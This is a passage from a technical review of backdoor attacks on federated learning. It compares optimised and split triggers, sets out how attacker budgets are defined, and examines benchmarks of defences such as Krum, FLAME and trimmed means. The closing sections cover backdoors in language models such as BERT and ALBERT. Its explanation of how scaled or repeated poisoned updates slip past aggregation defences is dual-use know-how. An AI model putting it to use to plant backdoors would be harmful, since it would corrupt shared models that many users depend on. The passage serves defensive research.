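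Other attacks of this kind adapt the trigger to each image or to the target class. In *FTA* (2023), the attacker alternates between training the malicious model and training a generator that makes a small change to each image. *SPA* (2025) makes triggered images resemble the target class in the model's internal representation. The reasoning is that a fixed pattern conflicts with the target class's normal features, so the backdoor fades as honest clients' updates accumulate, whereas a trigger that shares those features should be harder to erase.

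A theorem by Wang and colleagues gives some reason to expect that such triggers need smaller changes to the model. Suppose that changing each of $k$ chosen inputs by less than $\varepsilon$ would make the existing network give the attacker's answers. Then, under certain conditions, someone can plant a backdoor for the original inputs by changing the weights $W_l$ of a single layer to $W_l'$, with

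$$\lVert W_l - W_l' \rVert \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of that layer's inputs, and it is larger when those inputs are easier to tell apart. A trigger that brings the inputs halfway to the target class halves $\varepsilon$, which also halves the bound if $\rho$ stays the same. With a smaller change to the model, the attacker has less need to enlarge the update. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that a client's training would find them.

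High success rates for optimised triggers are therefore plausible, but they do not show that data-only attacks match composite ones in general. If an attacker with an optimised trigger and an ordinary update beats one with a fixed trigger and an altered update, the trigger could explain the difference. A fair test would combine each trigger with each kind of update.

Such a test should also measure how often the trigger works on a clean model. An optimised pattern may already fool that model, in which case part of the measured success does not come from poisoned training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made the related point that, with pixel patterns in general, an attacker who can edit inputs at test time could often get the wrong answer from an unmodified model.

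Some of these attacks may also be composite. Dao and colleagues place IBA, which uses a trained trigger generator, in the same data-based group as A3FL. But *SABRE-FL* (2025) describes what appears to be the same attack as combining an optimised trigger with changes to selected parameters that ordinary training seldom updates. If that description applies to IBA, the full attack is composite, and its durability could come partly from the choice of parameters, as Neurotoxin's does.

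Optimised triggers also require more access than the simplest data poisoning. The attacker needs the current global model and has to change its training data after receiving that model, as does an attacker who makes images from malicious gradients.

### Which jobs the experiments support

The experiments most strongly support the first of the three reasons for altering an update, which is to help the backdoor survive averaging. An attacker that participates in only one round benefits greatly from enlarging its update, as the tests of different scaling factors show. An attacker that can participate every few rounds may not need to enlarge it, especially if the trigger is rare in honest clients' data.

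Neurotoxin's original experiments, in which the attackers were well matched, also provide most of the direct evidence that altering an update can help a backdoor outlast honest training. The size of the benefit is uncertain because it varied considerably with the trigger and the number of attacks, and a later adaptation did not reproduce the benefit.

Attackers who constrained their model updates got past inspection rules that stopped the data-only attacker, but they had also adapted their attacks to those rules. This makes their success harder to attribute to direct control over the update. Separating the two effects would require giving a data-only attacker the same knowledge of the defence and the same number of attempts to adapt its data.

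## The distributed backdoor attack and the question of attacker numbers

A fair comparison between two attacks also has to give them the same resources, including the number of malicious clients. This matters for the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), in which several clients divide a trigger among themselves. Xie, Huang and colleagues proposed it in *DBA* (2020) as an alternative to attacks in which every malicious client uses the same complete trigger. They reported that it was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than a single attacker with the whole trigger. The 2023 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* repeated the claims about strength and stealth. In 2026, Lian and colleagues argued that most of the advantage comes from having more attackers.

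### One trigger in four pieces

In the image version of DBA, the trigger is four short bars near the top-left corner of a picture. Four malicious clients each poison their own training data with only one of the bars. The server averages their updates with the honest ones as usual. At test time, the attacker uses pictures with all four bars, although no client has trained on such a picture.

The class of the distributed backdoor attack depends on whether the clients scale up their updates. They do in the version that Xie and colleagues list as composite. Lian and colleagues classify the attack as data only, although their appendix records that the original study multiplied updates by 100 in its image tasks and by 30 in a loan task. When they reproduced the scaled version, they chose a factor large enough for one update to replace the global model, as in model replacement.

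### What counts as the same budget

The original comparison gave the single attacker and the four distributed attackers the same total number of trigger pixels. Suppose the trigger consists of four bars of six pixels each, and each attacker poisons five pictures. A single attacker with the whole trigger adds 24 pixels to each of five pictures, 120 in all. Four attackers with one bar each add six pixels to each of 20 pictures, which also makes 120. But the four attackers poison four times as many pictures and send four updates instead of one.

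Lian and colleagues define the attacker's budget as a list of five quantities:

$$\mathcal{B} = (|\mathcal{M}|,\ U,\ P,\ \Omega,\ Q)$$

$|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of malicious clients, $U$ the number of malicious updates they submit, $P$ the number of poisoned samples behind those updates, $\Omega$ the total weight of those updates in the server's averages, and $Q$ the total number of trigger pixels. Two attacks are update-matched if they have the same $U$, $P$ and $\Omega$, and pixel-matched if they have the same $U$ and $Q$. A split-trigger attack and a complete-trigger attack cannot be both update-matched and pixel-matched, because a picture with one piece of the trigger has fewer trigger pixels than a picture with all four. The original comparison was neither update-matched nor pixel-matched, because $U$ differed.

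In their appendix, Xie, Huang and colleagues included a comparison with equal numbers of malicious updates. According to Lian and colleagues, Xie's group acknowledged that the comparison was not entirely fair, and its results varied between datasets.

### How later papers used the attack

Lian and colleagues searched nineteen primary studies of coordinated backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with a complete trigger delivered by the same attackers. The closest was a study of federated learning on graphs, which reported that single pieces of the trigger could work as well as the whole, but it compared two or three distributed attackers with one centralised attacker.

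Some extensions of DBA widened the difference in attacker numbers. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) gives each malicious client a different combination of pieces, excluding the empty and complete combinations. Four pieces give $2^4 - 2 = 14$ combinations and so 14 malicious clients, compared with four for ordinary DBA. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was still 79.5% after 120 rounds without malicious updates, but the comparison with DBA does not show how much the ten extra clients contributed to this result.

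Defence researchers also use DBA as a standard test. Lian and colleagues examined fifteen papers that use it as a baseline, all published at leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Eleven propose defences and four propose attacks. Four of the papers do not report how many clients run DBA, and eight do not report whether those clients join every round or only when the server samples them. Only one states whether the clients scale their updates, so it is unclear whether the other fourteen used a data-to-model attack or a composite one. The selection of papers is deliberate rather than exhaustive, but it includes well-known defences.

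### Separating attackers from pieces

Lian and colleagues simulated 875 training runs to measure the two effects separately. The main comparison has three arms, which share the same clients, data and sampling order.

| Arm | Malicious clients | Trigger on each poisoned picture | Malicious updates and poisoned pictures | Total trigger pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Complete | A quarter of B's, on average | A quarter of B's, on average |
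| B | 4 | Complete | Reference | Reference |
| C | 4 | One piece per client | Same as B | A quarter of B's |

The difference between B and A is the effect of adding attackers, and the difference between C and B is the effect of splitting the trigger. The original study effectively compared C with A, so its result combines both effects.

The experiments used 100 clients with unevenly distributed labels. The server sampled ten clients per round and averaged their updates with equal weights. In the main setting, the malicious clients could attack whenever the server sampled them over 200 rounds, so four attackers would send about 80 malicious updates in total and one attacker about 20. The attackers then left, and training continued for 100 rounds with only honest clients. In a second setting, the attackers joined every round for 20 rounds, so four attackers also sent 80 malicious updates.

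The main datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two kinds of network for each. Additional runs used a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images. The attackers did not scale their updates in the main experiment, but on CIFAR-10 they made six passes over their data in each round, while honest clients made two. Under a strict definition, this extra training counts as using the update route, but it was the same in all three arms.

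The next table gives the average success rate of the complete trigger over five repetitions, with random sampling and no defence. An MLP is a simple fully connected network. The other networks are convolutional (CNNs), a type designed for images.

| Dataset and network | A, end of attack | B, end of attack | C, end of attack | A, 100 rounds later | B, 100 rounds later | C, 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
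| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | 63.9% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 62.3% | 96.1% | 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small CNN | 29.9% | 94.4% | 40.6% | 19.0% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5% | 87.0% | 86.4% | 17.2% | 53.2% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3% | 81.1% | 75.4% | 23.7% | 60.8% | 44.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the split trigger easily outperforms the single attacker, as the original study reported. But four attackers who each use the complete trigger do at least as well, so splitting the trigger does not explain the advantage.

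In every setting where Lian and colleagues measured the effect of adding attackers, the success rate rose in every repetition, with average gains of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The largest gain came from a test with 14 attackers. With four attackers, the largest average gain was 64.6 points. The smallest gain came in a setting where the single attacker already succeeded about 92% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

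When both arms had the same opportunity for tuning, splitting the trigger changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points on average. The small CNN in the table falls outside this range, with splitting lowering the success rate by 53.8 points by the end of the attack, because the researchers used the shortest attacker training that let arm B reach 90%. This was two passes over the data, and the model often failed to learn the split trigger in that time. When they chose the best of two, four or six passes for each arm separately, both arms did best with six, and splitting raised the success rate by 0.8 points by the end of the attack and 4.9 points after 100 honest rounds.

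The same objection applies to some of the gains from adding attackers, because Lian and colleagues did not retune arm A. With the small CNNs, a single attacker might have done better with more than two passes, so the largest gains may be exaggerated. On CIFAR-10, all the attackers had the longest training the researchers considered, so the gains of about 35 points are more reliable.

### One attacker that attacks four times

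The extra attackers matter mainly because they send more updates. Lian and colleagues showed this by reproducing the scaled version of DBA on CIFAR-10, in which four attackers each send one enlarged update, in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. They compared it with three other composite attacks: four attackers using the complete trigger, one attacker that attacks once, and one that attacks in all four rounds.

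Every version reached a success rate of 90% to 98% right after the last malicious update. The differences appeared over the next 100 honest rounds. The split trigger retained 8.5 points more than a single attacker that attacked once, which reproduces the advantage reported in the original DBA paper. Four attackers with the complete trigger retained 22.8 points more than the attacker that attacked once. A single attacker that attacked four times retained 6.1 points less than those four.

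Since the split trigger finished 12.8 points behind the four attackers with the complete trigger, the single repeated attacker must have beaten it by 6.7 points. So one client that the server samples four times can do better than four clients that each use a piece of the trigger. In practice, an attacker with one phone among a million cannot expect the server to sample it four times, so controlling more clients is the obvious way to send more updates.

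### Pieces in the corners

Splitting the trigger did help when the attackers placed the pieces far apart. In DBA's usual layout, the four bars are a few pixels apart. Lian and colleagues moved the bars to the image's four corners and compared the split trigger with a complete trigger in the same layout. The table gives the split trigger's lead, in percentage points, after 100 honest rounds.

| Dataset and network | Usual compact layout | Pieces in the four corners |
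|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −9.6 | +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −16.5 | +10.0 |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −7.0 | +18.5 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | −1.3 | +2.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small CNN with short training | −54.0 | −48.4 |

In the first four rows, the corner version of the split trigger won in every repetition. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, moving the bars to the corners raised the split trigger's success by 28.5 points but the complete trigger's by only 2.3. The reason is unclear, because this changes both the bars' distance from one another and their position in the picture. The researchers did not retest the small CNNs with longer training in this layout, so the last row may again reflect the tuning problem.

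Lian and colleagues also tested whether the model needs all the pieces of the trigger, and none of the models they tested met their criterion for needing every piece. Dao and colleagues, by contrast, describe DBA as a backdoor that activates only when all the necessary fragments are present. In Lian and colleagues' main experiment, the best single piece typically worked 86% as well as the complete trigger after split training, compared with 19% when the attackers had trained on the complete trigger. Split training thus produced several triggers that partly worked on their own. None of the fifteen papers that use DBA as a baseline tested single pieces, so they could have missed a piece that still worked.

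The evidence on stealth is also mixed. Lian and colleagues tested Multi-Krum, FLAME (which clusters updates, clips them and adds noise) and FLTrust (which compares each update with one the server computes from its own clean data). On CIFAR-10 with the compact layout, these defences accepted a slightly smaller share of the split attackers' updates than of the others. They also limited the split backdoor to 3.0–8.8% success, compared with 9.4–27.7% for the complete one.

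Repairing the finished model was harder when the trigger pieces were in the corners. The repair used Neural Cleanse, which searches for a pattern that acts as a trigger and then retrains the model to ignore it. Afterwards, the split backdoor still worked 58.4% of the time and the complete one 35.4%. The repair also suppressed the single pieces. It used 100 clean images, which a federated server usually lacks.

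### When the server samples attackers at random

Dao and colleagues had already found in 2025 that DBA did badly when the server sampled attackers at random. In their benchmark, the attacker controlled 10% of the clients, and the complete trigger had the same number of pixels whether or not the attackers split it. Over the last 30 rounds of the attack, with plain averaging, the split trigger worked 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, while an ordinary fixed trigger worked 58.2% of the time. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters grouped by writer, the split trigger worked 0.2% of the time and the fixed trigger 65.2%.

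They wrote that this directly contradicted the original study and attributed the difference to the lack of coordination. In the original multi-round image experiments, all the attackers joined every round, so the server averaged all the pieces together. With random sampling, different pieces arrive in different rounds. They reported that DBA worked better and lasted longer when they restored the original conditions.

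But the two studies made different comparisons. Dao and colleagues gave both triggers the same share of malicious clients, while Xie, Huang and colleagues compared four attackers with one. A split trigger can easily outperform a whole trigger used by one attacker but do worse than a whole trigger used by several, as it did on CIFAR-10 in the experiment by Lian and colleagues.

Their results also suggest that coordination matters more in some systems than in others. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the split backdoor's success rate after 100 honest rounds was 82% of the complete backdoor's with random sampling and 81% when all the attackers had joined every round. With the small CNN on Fashion-MNIST, having all the attackers join every round raised the split backdoor's success rate at the end of the attack from 40.6% to 78.0%. The near-total failure on FEMNIST, where the network was also small,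 could have a similar cause.

### How far the results reach

Lian and colleagues tested pixel-patch triggers on images, with at most 14 attackers, and used FedAvg in all runs without a defence. They did not test natural triggers such as racing stripes, text triggers, or triggers optimised by the attacker. They repeated each comparison only five times. Even when all five repetitions agree, a two-sided sign test gives $p = 2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so they report ranges and the number of repetitions that agree instead of claiming statistical significance.

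Of the 875 runs, 510 belonged to the planned experiment. The researchers added the other 365 after they knew the main results, and they call these exploratory. The findings about adding attackers and about the compact layout are based mainly on the planned runs. The corner layout, the attacker that attacked four times and the test with 14 attackers come from the exploratory runs. The study is a recent preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

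### Budgets in composite attacks

The same confusion can arise when someone compares a composite attack with a data-only one. On CIFAR-10, going from one attacker to four raised the success rate from 51.5% to 87.0% with no other change. If the four attackers had also altered their updates, an experimenter might have credited the whole gain to the composite attack.

Published attacks use such different numbers of attackers that their success rates are hard to compare. In SATA, a data-only attack, five of 50 clients are malicious and the server samples ten per round, so on average one update per round is malicious. The experiments on Cooperative DBA, which also rotates and rescales updates, put four attackers among the ten clients in every round. If Cooperative DBA had the higher success rate, the extra malicious updates could explain it.

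Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed the difference in budget by reporting how many attackers each method needed to be equally successful. Another solution is to keep the malicious clients, their rounds, their poisoned samples and their aggregation weight the same, and change only what they do to their updates.

Lian and colleagues tested a single attacker using their adaptation of Neurotoxin, which avoids the weights that changed most in the previous round. On CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin lowered the success rate by 7 to 8 points at the end of the attack and by 4 to 5 points after 100 honest rounds. Four ordinary attackers with the complete trigger had a success rate about 40 points higher than Neurotoxin's at both times. The adaptation may be weak, and its attacker took part only about once every ten rounds, while the attacker in the original Neurotoxin experiments took part in at least 40 consecutive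 rounds. The test is therefore weak evidence against Neurotoxin, and it does not show whether other ways of altering an update would help an attacker with the same budget.

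## Benchmarks of defences against each class of attack

The attackers' budget matters just as much when researchers compare defences, because a rule that blocks one enlarged update may not stop a long series of ordinary ones. In 2025, Dao and colleagues found that a trimmed mean cut the success rate of a one-round attack with enlarged updates on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 0.8%. When the attackers sent ordinary updates over many rounds, the success rate rose from 58.2% without a defence to 82.6% with the trimmed mean.

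### What each rule does to an update

Suppose nine honest clients send updates of −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for one of the model's weights, which average to 0. A tenth client, which has trained on poisoned data, sends 0.25, or 2.5 if it multiplies its update by ten. The table shows how far the server then moves the weight.

| Server's rule | Attacker sends 0.25 | Attacker sends 2.5 |
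|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Clipping at 0.5, then averaging | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest values | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| Median | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Clipping cuts 2.5 to 0.5 but leaves 0.25 alone. In practice, norm clipping limits the length of the whole update and not each number separately. With a limit of $c$, the server replaces an update $u$ with

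$$u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert u \rVert}\right)$$

so an update that is too long keeps its direction and shrinks to length $c$.

The trimmed mean removes the attacker's 2.5, but it also removes the −0.3 that would have cancelled the honest 0.3, which leaves a shift of 0.038. If the attacker sends 0.25 instead, the trimmed mean removes the honest 0.3 and keeps the attacker's value. That value then counts for an eighth of the average instead of a tenth, so the trimmed mean moves the weight further than the plain average does.

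With an even number of clients, the median is the average of the two middle values, so the attacker moves it by 0.025 in both cases. RFA extends the median to whole updates by using their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.

Krum also compares whole updates. It gives client $i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $u_i$, $n$ is the number of clients in the round, and $f$ is the number of attackers that the server expects. The server then uses only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several updates with low scores.

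Blanchard and colleagues' 2017 guarantee for Krum requires $n > 2f + 2$, which means that Krum must count more neighbours than there are attackers. (Xie and colleagues print the inequality the wrong way round, as $f > (n-2)/2$.) If a server with ten clients is configured for five attackers, which breaks the condition, it counts only three neighbours. Four attackers with nearly identical updates could then get the lowest scores, however far they are from everyone else. If the server is configured for three attackers, the most that the condition allows, it counts five neighbours. Each of the four attackers' scores then includes two distant honest updates, while each honest client's score only needs to include the other five honest clients.

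FoolsGold measures how alike the clients' updates are over time by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u_i, u_j) = \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert\,\lVert u_j \rVert}$$

FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates have too high a cosine similarity to each other, but a lone attacker has no partner sending similar updates. Cosine similarity is 1 when two updates point the same way, whatever their lengths, so enlarging an update doesn't change its similarity to others.

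The robust learning rate (RLR) takes a vote on each weight. If $u_{ij}$ is the number that client $i$ sends for weight $j$, the server uses the learning rate

$$\eta_j = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(u_{ij})\right| \ge \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, five clients send positive numbers and four send negative ones, so the sum of the signs is 1. With a threshold $\theta$ of 4, the server would move the weight opposite to the average. This works against an attacker whose updates most clients don't match, but it also reverses honest learning wherever clients' updates conflict.

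FLAME clusters the updates, discards those outside the main group, then clips the rest and adds noise. The filtering and clipping are meant to reduce the noise needed, since noise also harms the model's ordinary performance.

Some of these rules can detect more than the one-weight example suggests. A malicious update might be an unusual combination of values that each lie within the range of honest updates. Krum, FoolsGold and FLAME might detect this, but a trimmed mean or a median treats each weight separately.

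### Assigning defences to classes

Xie and colleagues list FoolsGold as a defence against poisoned data and Krum as a defence against tampered updates, although even a data-only attack reaches the server as an update. The other two defences they group with FoolsGold also examine updates or weights. In one, the operator names a class that the attacker might have targeted, and the server looks for clusters among the parts of the updates that affect that class. The other, Sniper, looks for the largest group of clients whose models are all close to one another. If the group includes more than half of the clients, the server averages their models. Otherwise, it relaxes its definition of "close" and tries again.

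These defences depend more on assumptions about the clients than on whether the attackers tampered with data or updates. FoolsGold assumes that malicious updates are more alike than honest ones. ELITE, which Xie and colleagues list under tampered updates, assumes that honest updates point in roughly the same direction and malicious ones don't, and it discards the clients that add most to the disorder of a round. To choose between them, an operator needs to know how different the clients' data are and whether the attackers coordinate, neither of which can be determined from the class of attack alone.

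On CIFAR-10, an operator who chose a defence by attack class would have chosen the wrong one. When Dao and colleagues tested repeated data poisoning with a fixed trigger, the backdoor worked 86.5% of the time with FoolsGold and 5.1% with Krum. FoolsGold did better against other triggers. It held the success rate of the edge-case attack to 14.5%, compared with 46.6% for plain averaging, although the rate peaked at 92.3%.

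Dao and colleagues instead sort defences by when they act: during the clients' training, or before, during or after aggregation. From this, an operator can see what each defence needs access to, but not which attacks it will stop.

### Repeated poisoning and a single enlarged attack

BackFed, a benchmark by Dao and colleagues, includes 14 attack methods and 17 defences. For the CIFAR-10 experiments, they trained a model for 2,000 rounds without attackers, reaching a clean accuracy of 74%. They then trained it for another 300 rounds with the defence switched on so that the model could adjust before the attack.

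Attackers controlled 10 of the 100 clients, and the server sampled ten clients per round. In the repeated attack, which is essentially data-to-model, the malicious clients poisoned 20 of the 64 images in each batch whenever they were sampled over 300 rounds. This gives an average of about one malicious update per round, or about 300 in all. Training then continued for 300 rounds without attacks. In the single attack, which is essentially composite, the malicious clients took part in one round and enlarged their updates, as in model replacement.

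The researchers repeated the comparison on handwritten characters from 3,550 writers, with 30 clients per round. The table gives the average success rate of a fixed trigger.

| Server's rule | CIFAR-10, repeated | CIFAR-10, single enlarged | Handwriting, repeated | Handwriting, single enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 99.4% | 65.2% | 87.6% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 0.5% |
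| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 85.6% | 0.5% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| RFA | 81.0% | 23.3% | 99.4% | 0.5% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| RLR | 11.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Norm clipping, the trimmed mean and RFA all do much better against the enlarged updates than against the ordinary ones, roughly as the one-weight example suggests. FoolsGold fails completely against the single attack on both datasets, which is unsurprising because it ignores the size of updates.

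The two attacks differed in the number of malicious updates as well as their size, because one lasted 300 rounds and the other lasted one. A comparison that varied only the size would be cleaner. A backdoor planted in a single round can fade over the many honest rounds that follow. The benchmark usually reports the average over the last 30 rounds of a long attack, so it is also unclear which rounds the average covers for the single-round attack.

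The trimmed mean and RFA did worse against repeated poisoning than the plain average did. One likely reason is that discarding honest values gives the attacker a larger share, as in the example. The server's learning rate may be another. In a separate test, Dao and colleagues found that a higher rate made a backdoor easier to plant but quicker to fade. The trimmed mean shows the same pattern when compared with the plain average. The CIFAR-10 backdoor stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack with plain averaging, but for only 20 with the trimmed mean and six with the median. The researchers set the server's learning rate to 0.1 in every defence that has one, which could explain part of the difference if the plain average moved the model less in each round than the trimmed mean did.

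### Why Krum's result reversed

Krum did well against repeated poisoning on CIFAR-10 but badly against the single attack with enlarged updates. Dao and colleagues explain that Krum selected the enlarged updates because they were closer to each other, though far from the honest ones.

This explanation seems incomplete. If Krum's condition holds, Krum can select an update from a tight group of distant ones only if the group includes at least half of the clients in the round. A trimmed mean would probably have failed in that case too, but it held the attack to 0.8%. Enlarging the updates also increases the distances between the attackers' updates, especially since the attackers in this benchmark trained on different data. The server's assumed number of attackers may have been too high, so that Krum counted too few neighbours, as in the example with four attackers out of ten.

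The number of attackers in the round would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't give it. Dao and colleagues write that all the malicious clients take part, which would mean that all ten clients in the round were attackers, but this is presumably wrong because several defences worked. Krum stopped both attacks on the handwriting data, so the reversal may come from the attackers' share of the CIFAR-10 round rather than from the enlarged updates themselves.

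Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker can get Krum to select its model even without scaling up its update. The server then has a fully backdoored model after one round, whereas averaging would have diluted the backdoor.

### Different triggers within one class

How well a defence works can also depend on the trigger. All the attacks in the next table poisoned data repeatedly and did not scale their updates. Their triggers were a fixed patch, a rare kind of input, a patch optimised by A3FL, and a change that IBA's trained generator made to each image.

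| Trigger | CIFAR-10, plain average | CIFAR-10, Krum | Handwriting, plain average | Handwriting, Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 5.1% | 65.2% | 0.2% |
| Edge case | 46.6% | 32.5% | 91.6% | 96.5% |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 31.9% | 60.1% | 3.4% |
| IBA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 100.0% |

Knowing that an attack is data-to-model is not enough to predict whether Krum will stop it. In 2020, Wang and colleagues found that Krum stopped the data-only version of the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, but in a newer result on handwriting, Krum did slightly worse than plain averaging. Natural differences between writers could explain the newer result, since they might make an unusual update harder to recognise.

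No aggregation rule in the benchmark reliably stopped IBA. Its lowest success rates were 60.8% on CIFAR-10 and 73.9% on handwriting, both with RLR. A3FL was easier to stop, at least on handwriting, where it did no better than the fixed patch even without a defence. Dao and colleagues suggest that small greyscale pictures give the attacker less room to optimise a trigger.

These figures overstate how much the poisoning contributed. On CIFAR-10, optimised triggers worked up to 60% of the time before the attackers had poisoned the model. Such triggers exploit a weakness that ordinary training leaves in the model, and no rule for combining updates is likely to remove it. IBA succeeded 60.8% of the time against RLR, which is close to that starting point, so RLR may have blocked most of what the poisoning would have added.

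The published attack code also inflated some results. A3FL's official code allowed triggered images to contain pixel values outside the valid range. When Dao and colleagues corrected this, the attack became significantly less effective, though it still reached the 96.9% in the table.

The time needed to optimise a trigger may be a weakness that a server can exploit without inspecting updates. IBA requires malicious clients to keep training the generator until its triggers work often enough on their own copies of the model. In a version of the benchmark for a 2026 conference, Dao and colleagues report that most backdoor attacks need so much time and computation that a deadline set by the server could stop them. A deadline would also exclude honest clients with slow phones, and an attacker with faster hardware might still meet it.

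### Filters and their false alarms

Dao and colleagues also measured each filter's precision (the share of discarded updates that were malicious) and recall (the share of malicious updates that were discarded). Multi-Krum did best on CIFAR-10, with both at about 83% for a fixed trigger and a backdoor success rate of 12.2%. But the researchers gave the server the exact number of malicious updates in each round, and it discarded that many, so precision and recall were necessarily equal. Multi-Krum therefore also raised no false alarms in rounds without attackers, because the number to discard was zero.

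Multi-Krum recognised updates from A3FL and IBA about as often, with a precision of 84.5% and 81.8%, yet those backdoors still worked 60.5% and 100% of the time. (The paper's text describes detection as near random for these attacks, but its table contradicts this for Multi-Krum.) Optimised triggers therefore succeeded here because a few poisoned updates and the model's existing weakness to the trigger were enough, not because the updates were harder to recognise.

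FLAME did much worse. With the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, it caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4.1% of the updates it discarded were malicious. Discarding updates at random would have been more precise, since about 15% of the clients were malicious in rounds with at least one attacker. Removing honest clients gave the attackers more weight, and the backdoor worked 84.2% of the time, compared with 58.2% for plain averaging.

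In 2026, Lian and colleagues got better results from FLAME on the same dataset, with attack success rates of at most 27.7% for a complete trigger in the compact layout. They used four malicious clients among 100, whereas Dao and colleagues used ten, and the two implementations may also have differed. Dao and colleagues warn that FLAME is sensitive to the settings of its clustering algorithm and that poor tuning could make it reject honest clients.

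The filters ranked differently on the handwriting data than on CIFAR-10. DeepSight, which inspects the submitted models for signs of a backdoor before clustering them, detected 10.4% of malicious updates on CIFAR-10 and 93.7% on the handwriting data. Multi-Krum's recall fell from 83.0% to 26.3%, even though the server was still given the number of attackers.

A defence can also look effective because it discards nearly every update. BackdoorIndicator, which adds a small test task to the global model and checks how the clients' models respond to it, caught 93.5% of A3FL's updates on CIFAR-10 and held the attack's success rate to 17.2%. But only 12.9% of the updates it discarded were malicious, about the share expected from discarding every update in the round. In the handwriting experiments, its false positive rate was 99.1% in rounds without attackers.

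Aggregation rules can have a similar cost. When Dao and colleagues trained handwriting models from scratch with no attack, they got these accuracies:

| Rule | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 74.8% |
| Norm clipping | 73.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 70.8% |
| RFA | 68.9% |
| Krum | 68.2% |
| Median | 54.1% |
| RLR | 27.9% |
| FoolsGold | 10.2% |

RLR's near-perfect defence against fixed triggers on handwriting is less impressive because few operators would accept a model that is right 28% of the time. The model may have been more accurate in the attack experiments, which started from a model already trained with plain averaging. RLR was also unstable on CIFAR-10, where the fixed trigger's success rate averaged 11.3% at the end of the attack but reached 100% at some point in training. A collapsed model that labels everything as the target class also has a 100% success rate, so the peak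 can't be interpreted without the clean accuracy from the same rounds.

### Retests of attacks built to last

Some composite attacks alter the update to make a backdoor persist. The benchmark retested two of these, Neurotoxin and a newer attack. *Chameleon* (Dai and Li, 2023) links how quickly a backdoor fades to the relationship between poisoned and ordinary images. Its attack uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent some images similarly and others differently.

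Dao and colleagues combined each attack with a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, and the server used plain averaging. The effectiveness of both attacks depended on whether the malicious clients trained on the same data. In the studies that introduced these attacks, the attackers shared a dataset, whereas in the benchmark each attacker normally has its own.

The researchers' explanation is that attackers with different data change different weights. Their combined changes then overlap more with the weights that honest clients use, and honest training erases the backdoor sooner. For Neurotoxin, this presumably applies when each attacker uses its own data to decide which weights to avoid. If the attackers all used the previous round's combined update, they would avoid the same weights. Either way, the benefit of altering the update depends partly on the data, so a benchmark that tests the two routes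 separately could miss this dependence.

### Four clients instead of a hundred

Aggregation rules behave differently when there are very few clients. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested a backdoor in a four-client system that learns to predict engine faults. The backdoor worked 94.9% of the time with plain averaging, 49.8% with a trimmed mean or a median, and 6.4% with Krum.

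The trimmed mean and the median gave identical results because they are the same rule when there are four clients. Dropping the highest and lowest values leaves the middle two, and their average is the median. Krum's success is more surprising, because its guarantee requires more than four clients to cover even one attacker. Five repetitions in one system are not enough evidence to rely on Krum outside the conditions of its proof.

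Krum's results also varied more under attacks that only tried to make the model worse, with a standard deviation of 10.01 over the five repetitions, compared with 0.61 under the backdoor attack. Krum keeps only one of the four updates, so the model's quality depends heavily on which honest client it selects. The backdoor did not show up in the model's ordinary prediction error, which stayed close to normal under every rule.

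### Tests on language models

Most of these experiments use small image classifiers. *FedSecurity* (2023), a benchmark that also covers language models, tested Multi-Krum on BERT, an older language model, which the clients used to sort newsgroup posts by topic. In each round, one of the ten clients carried out model replacement, and the server averaged five of the ten submitted models. Multi-Krum brought accuracy closer to what it was without an attack.

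That result is encouraging for ordinary performance, but the trigger might still have worked. In a second test, one of seven clients attacked Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, by sending updates meant to disrupt training. Multi-Krum averaged two of the seven models and reduced the harm, measured by the model's loss on test data. Loss is a suitable measure for this attack because the attacker was trying to raise it.

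Dao and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on language models, but not defences against them. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, to recognise the sentiment of tweets, and trained a smaller network to predict the next word in Reddit comments. Attackers controlled 10% of the clients, poisoned all of their samples and used model replacement over 200 rounds. The attack's success rate stayed above 95% during those rounds and for 200 rounds afterwards. ALBERT's clean accuracy dropped by more than three percentage points when the attack began but later recovered.

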